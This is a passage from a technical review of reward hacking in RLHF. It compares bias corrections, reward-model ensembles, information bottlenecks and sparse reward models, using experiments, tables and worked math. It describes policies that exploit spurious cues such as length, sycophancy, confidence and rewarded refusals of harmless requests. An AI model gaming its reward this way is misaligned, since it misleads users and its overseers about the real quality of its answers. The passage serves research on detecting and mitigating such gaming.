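The theorem assumes that the test answers come from a different source than the starting model, as they do in public benchmarks. A developer could avoid this limit by sampling answers from the starting model instead. The optimal policy only reweights those answers by e^(reward/λ), so the developer could work out what that policy does from a large enough sample with both rewards and every cue recorded. Measuring only accuracy on the sample would not be enough, because doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but has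 the same effect on the optimal policy as halving the KL penalty. Strong optimization also favors answers that the starting model rarely writes, so the sample might have to be enormous.

The direct solution is to optimize a policy against each version of the reward, then measure the gold reward and the spurious cues in its answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is sufficient, although the proof nearly restates the definitions, since these quantities define the outcomes. They recommend using best-of-n or a short training run with at least two unrelated starting models, and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy. Even then, the policy might have shifted to a cue that nobody measured.

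They also retested a published length correction that fits a smooth curve to the relationship between reward and length across a whole dataset, then subtracts it. For five reward models on AlpacaEval prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But this figure pools answers to different prompts, while a policy gains only by choosing among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four most recent reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was larger in size than before. On school math problems, all five tended to score longer answers higher. Best-of-n with the corrected scores lowered the length-adjusted win rate in two cases and raised it in two others, and it reduced math accuracy by 3.6 points with one reward model.

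Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published attempts to correct biases and found that none provided enough evidence to show the mitigation worked. In five, the gold reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the decline appeared only in Lamparth and colleagues' retests. Another 12 reported better policies but not what happened to the other cues. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on a policy's true quality. None of the 30 measured how confident the optimized policies were. The corrections may have worked, but the published results can't rule out substitution.

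### Corrections that seem to have worked

A developer might avoid substitution by correcting several cues at once. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, do this while training the reward model. Their method, PRISM, adds two terms to the usual loss. One penalizes the squared correlation between the score and each cue across a batch of answers. The other demands a larger score difference when the chosen and rejected answers have similar cues, which pushes the reward model to find some other difference between them. The cues include length, variety of vocabulary and GPT-4o's ratings of properties such as sycophancy. (GPT-4o also rates helpfulness, which is hardly a spurious cue.)

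Ye and colleagues tested PRISM on RM-Bench, a benchmark that checks whether reward models can spot subtle errors despite differences in style. An ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length and more weakly with tone and sycophancy. With PRISM, all three correlations were close to zero, and accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the next-best reward model in the comparison.

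They also used PRISM to choose the best of eight answers and to label preference pairs for DPO. In both uses, PRISM produced higher win rates than an ordinary reward model and two other debiasing methods, with answers of moderate length. But they did not train a policy against PRISM with reinforcement learning, and best-of-8 allows a KL divergence of at most 1.2 nats. The near-zero correlations come from a fixed test set, so they can't show which cues a strongly optimized policy would exploit. Training with PRISM might also have led the reward model to use cues outside PRISM's list, much as the networks in Shah and colleagues' experiments learned complex features when the simple one was missing.

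In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) edited a trained reward model instead. They chose five cues: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each cue, they found the neurons whose activity correlated with it most strongly and fixed them at their median values. This changed less than 2% of the neurons.

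Most of these neurons were in early layers, so a reward could look spread out at the last layer while depending on a few early neurons, as in the earlier bullet-point example.

The edit had little effect on the reward models' measured bias. On pairs where the better answer was shorter, it raised the accuracy of the reward model FsfairX from 77.9% to 78.0%, while a simple length penalty raised it to 85.1%. Shinoda and colleagues used two edited reward models to label answers to 60,000 prompts and trained two policies on the labels with DPO. Policies trained on these labels had length-adjusted win rates 0.4 to 4.4 points higher than policies trained on the unedited models' labels, across all four combinations of reward model and policy. Unadjusted win rates rose in three of the four. The length penalty raised the length-adjusted rates more but lowered all four unadjusted rates.

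This suggests that editing a few neurons can improve preference labels without shortening answers too much. It is weaker evidence about exploitability, because in this setup the reward model labels a fixed set of answers once, and the policy never searches for new answers that score higher.

### Reinforcement learning against an edited reward model

The strongest evidence that removing cues can work comes from Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, because they trained policies against an edited reward model with reinforcement learning. Their method changes only the reward vector w in the last layer. They first train a variant of a sparse autoencoder with one feature for each named cue, such as length, confidence or sycophancy. For each cue, they then find the direction c in which the reward model's activations vary together with that feature, and reduce the part of w that lies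 along it:

edited w = w − s × (w·c / c·c) × c

The method uses the strength s that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, it uses the answers and their original scores, but no human preference labels, to select which cues to correct.

Correcting several cues raised average accuracy across five reward models by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three tests of bias. Correcting only the highest-ranked cue produced most of that gain, with increases of 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points. The most useful correction differed between datasets and reward models, so no single cue dominated everywhere.

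When Liu and colleagues replaced c with the feature's own direction in the autoencoder, which normally determines the feature's weight in the reward, the gains from correcting one cue shrank to about half a point on each test. The rest of the cue's influence must therefore reach the score through other directions in the activations. Someone who measured only the feature that best tracks length could greatly underestimate how much the reward depends on length.

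For the training experiment, Liu and colleagues used GRPO with a reward model built on Mistral 7B. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the policies' answers:

| Policy | Reward used in training | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (starting policy) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
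| Llama-3.2-3B | None (starting policy) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training on the original reward made both policies wordier and more sycophantic. With the edited reward, sycophancy fell below its starting level in both, while verbosity rose only slightly in Qwen and fell in Llama. Qwen's quality also improved more than with the original reward, so the edit can't simply have weakened the training. For Llama, the edit prevented a recognizable kind of failure but didn't improve overall quality, which was the same with either reward. The Llama result fits the weaker version of the hypothesis.

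Verbosity and sycophancy both fell, so the policies show no sign of replacing one with the other. But the judge did not rate confidence, the cue that rose in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. The scores also cover only the end of training, so they don't show whether the edit moved the peak in gold reward to a larger KL budget.

The two reinforcement learning experiments may disagree because their reward models had different problems. Surface cues strongly influenced the Mistral reward model's scores. On human comparisons selected because style conflicted with preference, it chose the preferred answer only 20% of the time before the edit and 56% afterward. Correcting those cues seems to have helped. The Skywork reward model, in contrast, had not harmed confidence or factual accuracy before the researchers added a length penalty. Length probably wasn't a dominant cue for that model, and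 penalizing it hurt.

We would expect this if dominance matters, but the corrections also differed. Liu and colleagues limited theirs to protect accuracy, while the length penalty had no such limit. Applying both corrections to both reward models would show which difference was responsible.

### Measuring concentration on optimized answers

A reward model's linear reliance on a cue can depend on the answers used to estimate it. The fitted weights would be the same on any varied set of answers if the score were exactly a weighted sum of the cues, but real reward models are more complicated. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that included the square of one spurious cue, which we can think of as length. The estimated reliance on length was 1.0 on one set of answers and −1.4 on another whose average length was 1.5 standard deviations lower. With the same reward and starting model, subtracting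 the first estimate led to a harmful substitution, and subtracting the second led to a contaminated success.

Measures of concentration can shift in the same way, for instance if a reward responds mostly to length once answers become unusually long. They can also change after a correction, even if the reward is exactly linear. In the earlier example with length, confidence and quality, each feature's share of the score's variance is its weight times its covariance with the score, divided by that variance. Under the original reward, length accounts for 45% of the variance, quality for 55% and confidence for none. After length is removed, confidence accounts for 20%. Someone who looked only at the original shares would have had no reason to watch confidence, although its weight was 0.5 all along.

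Researchers should therefore measure concentration again after every correction, and on answers that optimization has selected. Best-of-n can supply these answers without training a policy. For each prompt, one could split the score difference between the winning answer and an ordinary one into feature contributions, then see how their participation ratio changes as n grows. If it falls steadily, the reward is more concentrated under optimization than on ordinary answers. But reinforcement learning can optimize further than best-of-n, so this test could miss a feature that becomes dominant late in training.

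## Do ensembles and regularizers help by changing how the reward is spread?

Unlike correcting a cue directly, using an ensemble or a regularizer doesn't require a developer to name the cue first. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, and a regularizer adds a term to the training loss to discourage certain solutions. They seem to have opposite effects on the number of features behind the reward, because an ensemble's score draws on every feature that any member uses, while several recent regularizers push one model to use fewer. Yet both have reduced overoptimization in experiments.

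### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning several scores into one:

mean = average of the scores

worst case = lowest score

uncertainty-weighted = average − λ × variance of the scores

Here is how the rules treat three imaginary answers, with five members and λ = 0.5:

| Scores from the five members | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
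|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The three answers have the same mean score. The other two rules penalize the top answer, which only one member scores highly. But none of the rules show whether the five members that agree about the bottom answer are all correct or all wrong.

Coste and colleagues used the same kind of gold-model setup as Gao and colleagues, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. The five members of each ensemble trained on identical data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the last layer and the order of the training examples. In one version of the experiment, the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels, because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

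With best-of-n up to n = 12,500 (about 8.4 nats), ensembles of 44-million-parameter models ended with gold rewards up to about 30% higher than single reward models, and up to about 75% higher with the flipped labels. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring showed no overoptimization, but taking the mean did when the labels were flipped. All five members had learned from the same flipped labels, which probably gave them some shared errors that averaging couldn't remove. Still, the members must have disagreed about many of the answers that the mean scored too highly, or the other two rules wouldn't have helped.

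Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning with PPO. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to eliminate it, which considerably lowered the final gold reward. The ensembles kept their advantage when Coste and colleagues used larger reward models or more data.

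### Members that differ in pretraining

Varying only the fine-tuning seed adds little variety to an ensemble, because every member starts from the same pretrained network. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 models with different seeds, then fine-tuned each five times. They did this for three model sizes and three tasks, producing 25 reward models for each combination of size and task.

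Within each group, accuracy on familiar data was nearly identical. The largest reward models for Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different winners more than half the time, both for summarization and for dialogue. As reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point, the reward models disagreed more, especially those with different pretraining.

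Scores from such models aren't directly comparable because reward scores have no natural zero. The lowest of five scores might come from a model that gives every answer to that prompt a low score, rather than the model that rates this answer lowest relative to the others. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair toward a sum of zero.

Ensembles of five models with different pretraining generalized better than ensembles whose members had the same pretraining, and both kinds did better than single models. This is plausibly because different pretraining gives members different internal features, while different fine-tuning seeds mostly give them different weights on similar features. This explanation is an inference, because the study compared scores, not features.

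Even in the more varied ensembles, the members all made some similar errors, which combining them didn't fix. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, and policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Dialogue policies overused a few formulaic answer formats. Someone reading the outputs could easily recognize these failures. The weaker version of the hypothesis would predict this if the errors that survive averaging come from a few common features.

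Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data, which may partly explain why they reached a less optimistic conclusion than Coste and colleagues. Coste and colleagues used a gold model both to label the training data and to judge the results, so any mistake it passed on to all the proxies counted as correct.

### Shared and independent error

How much averaging helps depends on how much of the error the members share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula. If each of J models has error variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is c, then

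error variance of the average = σ² × (1/J + c × (J − 1)/J)

Suppose half of each model's error variance comes from an error shared by all members and half from an independent error, so c = 0.5. Averaging five models does not change the shared half but divides the independent half by five, so the error variance falls to 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 of its original value. The shared error then makes up 83% of the remaining variance, up from 50%.

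| Models averaged | Error variance left | Part of it that is shared | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 1.33 |
| 5 | 60% | 83% | 1.67 |
| 20 | 52.5% | 95% | 1.90 |
| Unlimited | 50% | 100% | 2 |

Averaging any number of these models, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, cannot reduce the error variance more than averaging two independent models would. If different pretraining lowered the correlation to 0.2, five models would reduce the error variance to 36% of a single model's, well below the level for twenty models at a correlation of 0.5.

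Afrin and Shihab connect this to best-of-n. If the errors have tails no thicker than a normal distribution's, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v log n) on average, where v is the error variance of the ensemble's score. This leaves out any constant that a model adds to the scores of all answers to a prompt. At n = 100, the bound is 3.0 for a single model with an error variance of 1, and 2.4 for the ensemble of five. The ensemble's bound reaches 3.0 only at about n = 2,150. Averaging delays exploitation considerably, but enough optimization will still exploit the error the models share.

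So an ensemble can be harder to exploit than one of its members even though its remaining error is more concentrated. This isn't a counterexample to the stronger version of the hypothesis, because the ensemble is also more accurate than its members. It also concerns a different kind of concentration, since an error shared by all five models can still involve hundreds of internal features in each.

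Averaging can also spread the reward by one measure while concentrating it by another. Suppose each of five models gives a weight of 0.4 to a feature they all use, and 0.1 to each of six features that no other model uses. The features are independent and have equal variance. In the average, the common feature keeps its weight of 0.4, while the weight of each of the 30 others falls to 0.02. The participation ratio of the weights rises from 4.5 to 5.8, but the common feature's share of the score's variance also rises, from 73% to 93%. A KL-optimal policy would divide its KL budget among the features in the same proportions as the variance. Unlike the weight caps in the malware detector, averaging doesn't reduce a large weight that all the models share.

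A feature that the ensemble's members share helps if it tracks accuracy and hurts if it tracks formatting, but we can't tell which it tracks from the members' scores alone. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that the scores stay the same if any quantity is added to each answer's true quality and subtracted from every model's error. Disagreement among members measures only their independent errors. Penalizing disagreement steers the policy away from those errors, so close agreement about the optimized answers is only weak evidence that the answers are good.

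Finding shared error requires an outside measure of quality, and that measure has errors too. Random errors in the gold reward model look like an error that all members share. In the example with c = 0.5, a gold model with an error variance of 0.2 would make the shared part of each member's error look like 58% instead of 50%. If the gold model makes the same mistakes as the ensemble, the measurement misses them. Eisenstein and colleagues recognized this risk because their larger evaluation model had trained on the same preferences as the ensemble members, so they also used a separate language model, PaLM 2, as a judge. Afrin and Shihab show that two quality measures with unrelated errors, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge, can together recover the true pattern.

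Monteiro Paes and colleagues reach a compatible result for policies that optimize the ensemble's mean under a KL penalty. As the ensemble grows, the policy's gold reward approaches what it would earn by optimizing the average of all the reward models that the training procedure might produce. The gap shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of models. If that average is biased, the policy optimizes the bias. The guarantee weakens as the KL penalty does, exponentially in the worst case, so a small ensemble may offer little protection against strong optimization. They ran no ensemble experiments.

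### Forcing the reward through a bottleneck

A regularizer could in principle remove an error that every ensemble member would share. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) try to do this in *InfoRM* with an information bottleneck, which is meant to keep the information in an answer that helps predict people's preferences and discard as much of the rest as possible.

For each answer, a language model produces an average μ and a standard deviation s for every dimension of a compressed representation. The method draws a random value for each dimension from the corresponding normal distribution, and a small network turns these values into a score. Training minimizes

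loss = preference loss + strength × (KL_chosen + KL_rejected)

where each KL term measures how far an answer's distributions are from a standard normal distribution. For one dimension, this is

KL = (μ² + s² − 1 − log s²) / 2

A dimension with μ = 0 and s = 1 for every answer adds no penalty, but it is pure noise and can't affect which answer scores higher on average. For the dimension to carry information, the network has to move μ or reduce s. Setting μ to 1 and s to 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.82 nats. A dimension is therefore worth using only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh its penalty.

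Miao and colleagues describe the bottleneck as filtering out spurious features, but any cue that helps predict the labels lowers the preference loss, whether or not it is spurious. Suppose that choosing the longer answer predicts 60% of preferences and choosing the more accurate one predicts 75%. Length can lower the preference loss from 0.693 to 0.673, and accuracy can lower it to 0.562. If representing each cue takes 1 nat per pair, a bottleneck strength between 0.02 and 0.13 removes length and keeps accuracy. If the percentages were swapped, the same bottleneck would keep length and remove accuracy, and the reward would still depend on one feature.

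In simulated PPO training, the gold reward kept rising throughout with InfoRM, even when 25% of the labels were wrong, whereas an ordinary reward model led to a decline. The policy and the largest reward models had 1.4 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. Miao and colleagues also tried adding KL penalties of different strengths to the ordinary reward model. Raising the penalty helped up to 0.001 and hurt beyond that, and no setting matched InfoRM.

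They then trained 7-billion-parameter policies with human preference data. On prompts asking for help, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy 54.5% of the time and a policy trained on an ordinary reward model 12.0% of the time; the rest were ties. Against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, the figures were 49.0% and 19.5%.

Miao and colleagues did not measure how many dimensions the score depended on, or how evenly it depended on them, so the claim that InfoRM's reward uses fewer features than an ordinary one is an inference. InfoRM also adds random noise to the representation during training, which might make a reward model more robust even if it used just as many features.

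InfoRM's compressed representation can also help detect overcautious, off-topic or repetitive answers. Most answers that GPT-4 flagged for these faults were far from the starting model's answers in the compressed space. In an ordinary reward model's representation, distance was only weakly linked to these faults. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found the same pattern with four language models and 15 datasets. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each dimension by how much it normally varies and allows for correlations between dimensions. They penalize this distance during reinforcement learning and calculate the proportion of answers far enough away to be statistical outliers.

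If the compressed features follow a normal distribution, this penalty is similar to a KL budget that applies only to changes in those features, so the policy can change everything else freely. As in the earlier theoretical example, concentration then does not affect the proxy gain from a linear reward.

However, outliers should be easier to spot when the reward uses few dimensions. Suppose exploited answers are shifted from normal by a total of four standard deviations across all dimensions, and the test flags the most distant 1% of ordinary answers. With ten dimensions, the average squared distance of exploited answers is 26, above the cutoff of 23.2. With 100 dimensions, it is 116, well below the cutoff of 135.8. A reward that uses few dimensions could therefore be easier to monitor even if it were no harder to exploit.

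### Sparse factors that can only add to the score

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, impose sparsity more directly. Their Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM), which they published in February 2026, replaces the usual last layer with 1,024 factors. The score is

r = Σ θ_k Φ_k

plus a constant. θ_k is how active factor k is on the answer, and Φ_k is a weight that stays the same for every answer. Neither can be negative.

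The model computes the score in these steps:

1. A language model turns the prompt and answer into an activation vector.
2. A small network uses that vector to set the shape and scale of a probability distribution for each θ_k. A cutoff sets many of the scales to zero, which switches those factors off.
3. The model draws each θ_k from its distribution, and draws the weights Φ_k from distributions that it also learned in training.
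4. It multiplies each activity by its weight and adds up the results.

Training uses the ordinary preference loss plus a penalty for moving the distributions away from ones that favor small values. This is meant to keep only a few factors active on each answer and to bring the weights of factors that don't help across the whole dataset close to zero.

No contribution is negative, so large contributions can't cancel within a single score as they can in an ordinary reward model, though they can still cancel in the difference between two scores. This would make concentration easy to measure, but Duan and colleagues do not report a participation ratio, a top-k share or the number of active factors. Any link between their results and concentration is therefore an inference.

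They compared several reward models built on Google's Gemma 2B and trained on 40,000 comparisons:

| Reward model | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 64.5% |
| Average of three ordinary models | 69.9% | 65.2% |
| InfoRM | 71.6% | 71.2% |
| BNRM | 74.2% | 72.5% |

Averaging three models that differed only in their seeds helped very little, as one would expect if they shared most of their errors.

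Duan and colleagues tested for overoptimization using best-of-n with up to 405 answers, or 5 nats of KL, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With reward models built on the newer Gemma 2, the ordinary model's proxy reward rose the most but its gold reward was the lowest, and they describe it as severely hacked. BNRM's gold reward kept up with its proxy reward. BNRM was also more accurate, getting 77.2% of held-out comparisons right, compared with 74.5% for the ordinary model. In the earlier linear example, that difference would produce about 8% more gold reward at the same KL budget, but it wouldn't make gold reward decline, so something besides accuracy probably contributed.

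Sparsity may not explain the improvement over the ordinary model. When Duan and colleagues made the penalty ten times weaker, the Gemma 2B version of BNRM still scored 72.7% on RewardBench, almost the same as before, so the improvement can't depend much on the penalty's strength. It might come from the non-negative design, the random sampling, the larger last layer or the learning rate, which was five times as high as the ordinary model's.

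BNRM reduced the correlation between scores and answer length from 0.488 to 0.123 on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answers are deliberately longer and better formatted. But accuracy on those questions improved by only 2.7 points and remained well below the 50% expected from guessing. Most of the model's errors there must have had some other cause, perhaps formatting. The model may also have relied more on other cues as it relied less on length, as in the experiments on reward bias substitution.

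The reinforcement learning results are mixed. Duan and colleagues trained two policies with PPO against an 8-billion-parameter BNRM and tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The average score rose from 67.5% to 75.0% for one policy, mostly because of large gains on two benchmarks, and from 62.1% to 62.3% for the other. (The paper reports gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points, but its averages for the starting policies don't match the scores it lists.) These benchmarks can't show when overoptimization begins.

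### Which features survive?

Ensembles and sparse regularizers might both work by weakening features that don't generalize. An ensemble weakens features that only a few members use, and a bottleneck or sparse penalty weakens features that predict preferences poorly. If so, how easily a reward model is exploited depends on which features it keeps, not how many. Neither method is then likely to remove a spurious cue that every model learns and that predicts preferences well.

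In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla tested what a bottleneck removes. They trained reward models with different strengths of compression on safety preference data, then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations just before and after the bottleneck. The spurious features they tracked disappeared after compression, but the features relevant to safety also became weaker. Ordinary reward models had a higher average score on RewardBench than even the best bottlenecked one.

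This is evidence against the idea that using fewer features is good in itself. It also shows that removing spurious features isn't enough if useful ones are lost too. Liu and Shukla conclude that their bottlenecks produced reward models that specialized in safety and were worse at predicting preferences in general. But in Duan and colleagues' comparison, InfoRM improved the average RewardBench score. Their preference data covered many kinds of dialogue, so features for general quality would have helped predict the labels and been worth keeping. The same features would have been less useful for predicting labels in safety data.

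The two studies may differ in more than their training data, and a sparse autoencoder can miss a feature that is still present. RewardBench measures accuracy on fixed pairs, so Liu and Shukla's results don't show whether the bottlenecked models would have been harder to exploit.

BNRM offers a closer look at the survivors. Duan and colleagues had GPT-5 describe some of the 20 factors with the largest weights:

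| Weight | What activates the factor |
|---|---|
| 0.0302 | Refusals of harmless requests, harmful instructions and other poor answers |
| 0.0293 | Very short answers, including brief refusals |
| 0.0289 | Step-by-step instructions with lists and headings |

One answer that strongly activated the top factor was a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. Since weights can't be negative, the activation raised the answer's score. GPT-5 described the bottom factor as responding more to instructional style than to correctness. A sparse reward can therefore keep surface cues that a policy could exploit.

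The three weights are also nearly equal. If the rest of the top 20 are similar, BNRM's reward is sparse but not dominated by one factor. BNRM may therefore have two separate effects, removing weak features and preventing a single feature from dominating. Checking this would require the features' contributions to the reward as well as their weights.

Duan and colleagues identified seven groups of factors in the main model, then compared two further runs, a different language model and a different dataset. Four groups appeared every time: shallow answers, step-by-step guidance, refusals and compliance with unsafe requests. An ensemble of such models would keep these factors, because averaging removes only what differs between members. The formulaic answers that Eisenstein and colleagues observed may have come from shared features like these.

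If the two remedies remove different errors, they should work better together. Take the earlier example, in which half of each model's error is shared, and suppose that quality itself has a variance of 1 and is independent of the errors:

| | Error variance | Correlation with gold reward | Accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.0 | 0.71 | 75% |
| Average of five | 0.6 | 0.79 | 79% |
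| One model without the shared error | 0.5 | 0.82 | 80% |
| Average of five without the shared error | 0.1 | 0.95 | 90% |

Removing the shared error from one model is slightly better than averaging five models, but doing both is far better than either. A real regularizer would remove only part of the shared error and could also remove useful features.

Miao and colleagues compared policies in a way that partly tests this. They set both a single InfoRM model and an ensemble of InfoRM models against an ordinary ensemble with uncertainty-weighted scoring, with GPT-4 as the judge. These are the win rates minus the loss rates, in percentage points:

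| Prompts | Single InfoRM model | Ensemble of InfoRM models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help | 19.3 | 33.1 |
| Attempts to elicit harmful answers | 33.4 | 40.1 |
| AlpacaFarm (general instructions) | 12.4 | 20.6 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 50.9 | 56.7 |

The ensemble of InfoRM models had the larger margin on all four sets of prompts. Averaging several models' weights into a single model, instead of using an ensemble, gave the same pattern. The bottleneck apparently left errors that differed between models, and combining the models reduced them. But Miao and colleagues didn't compare the InfoRM ensemble directly with a single InfoRM model or examine which features either one used.
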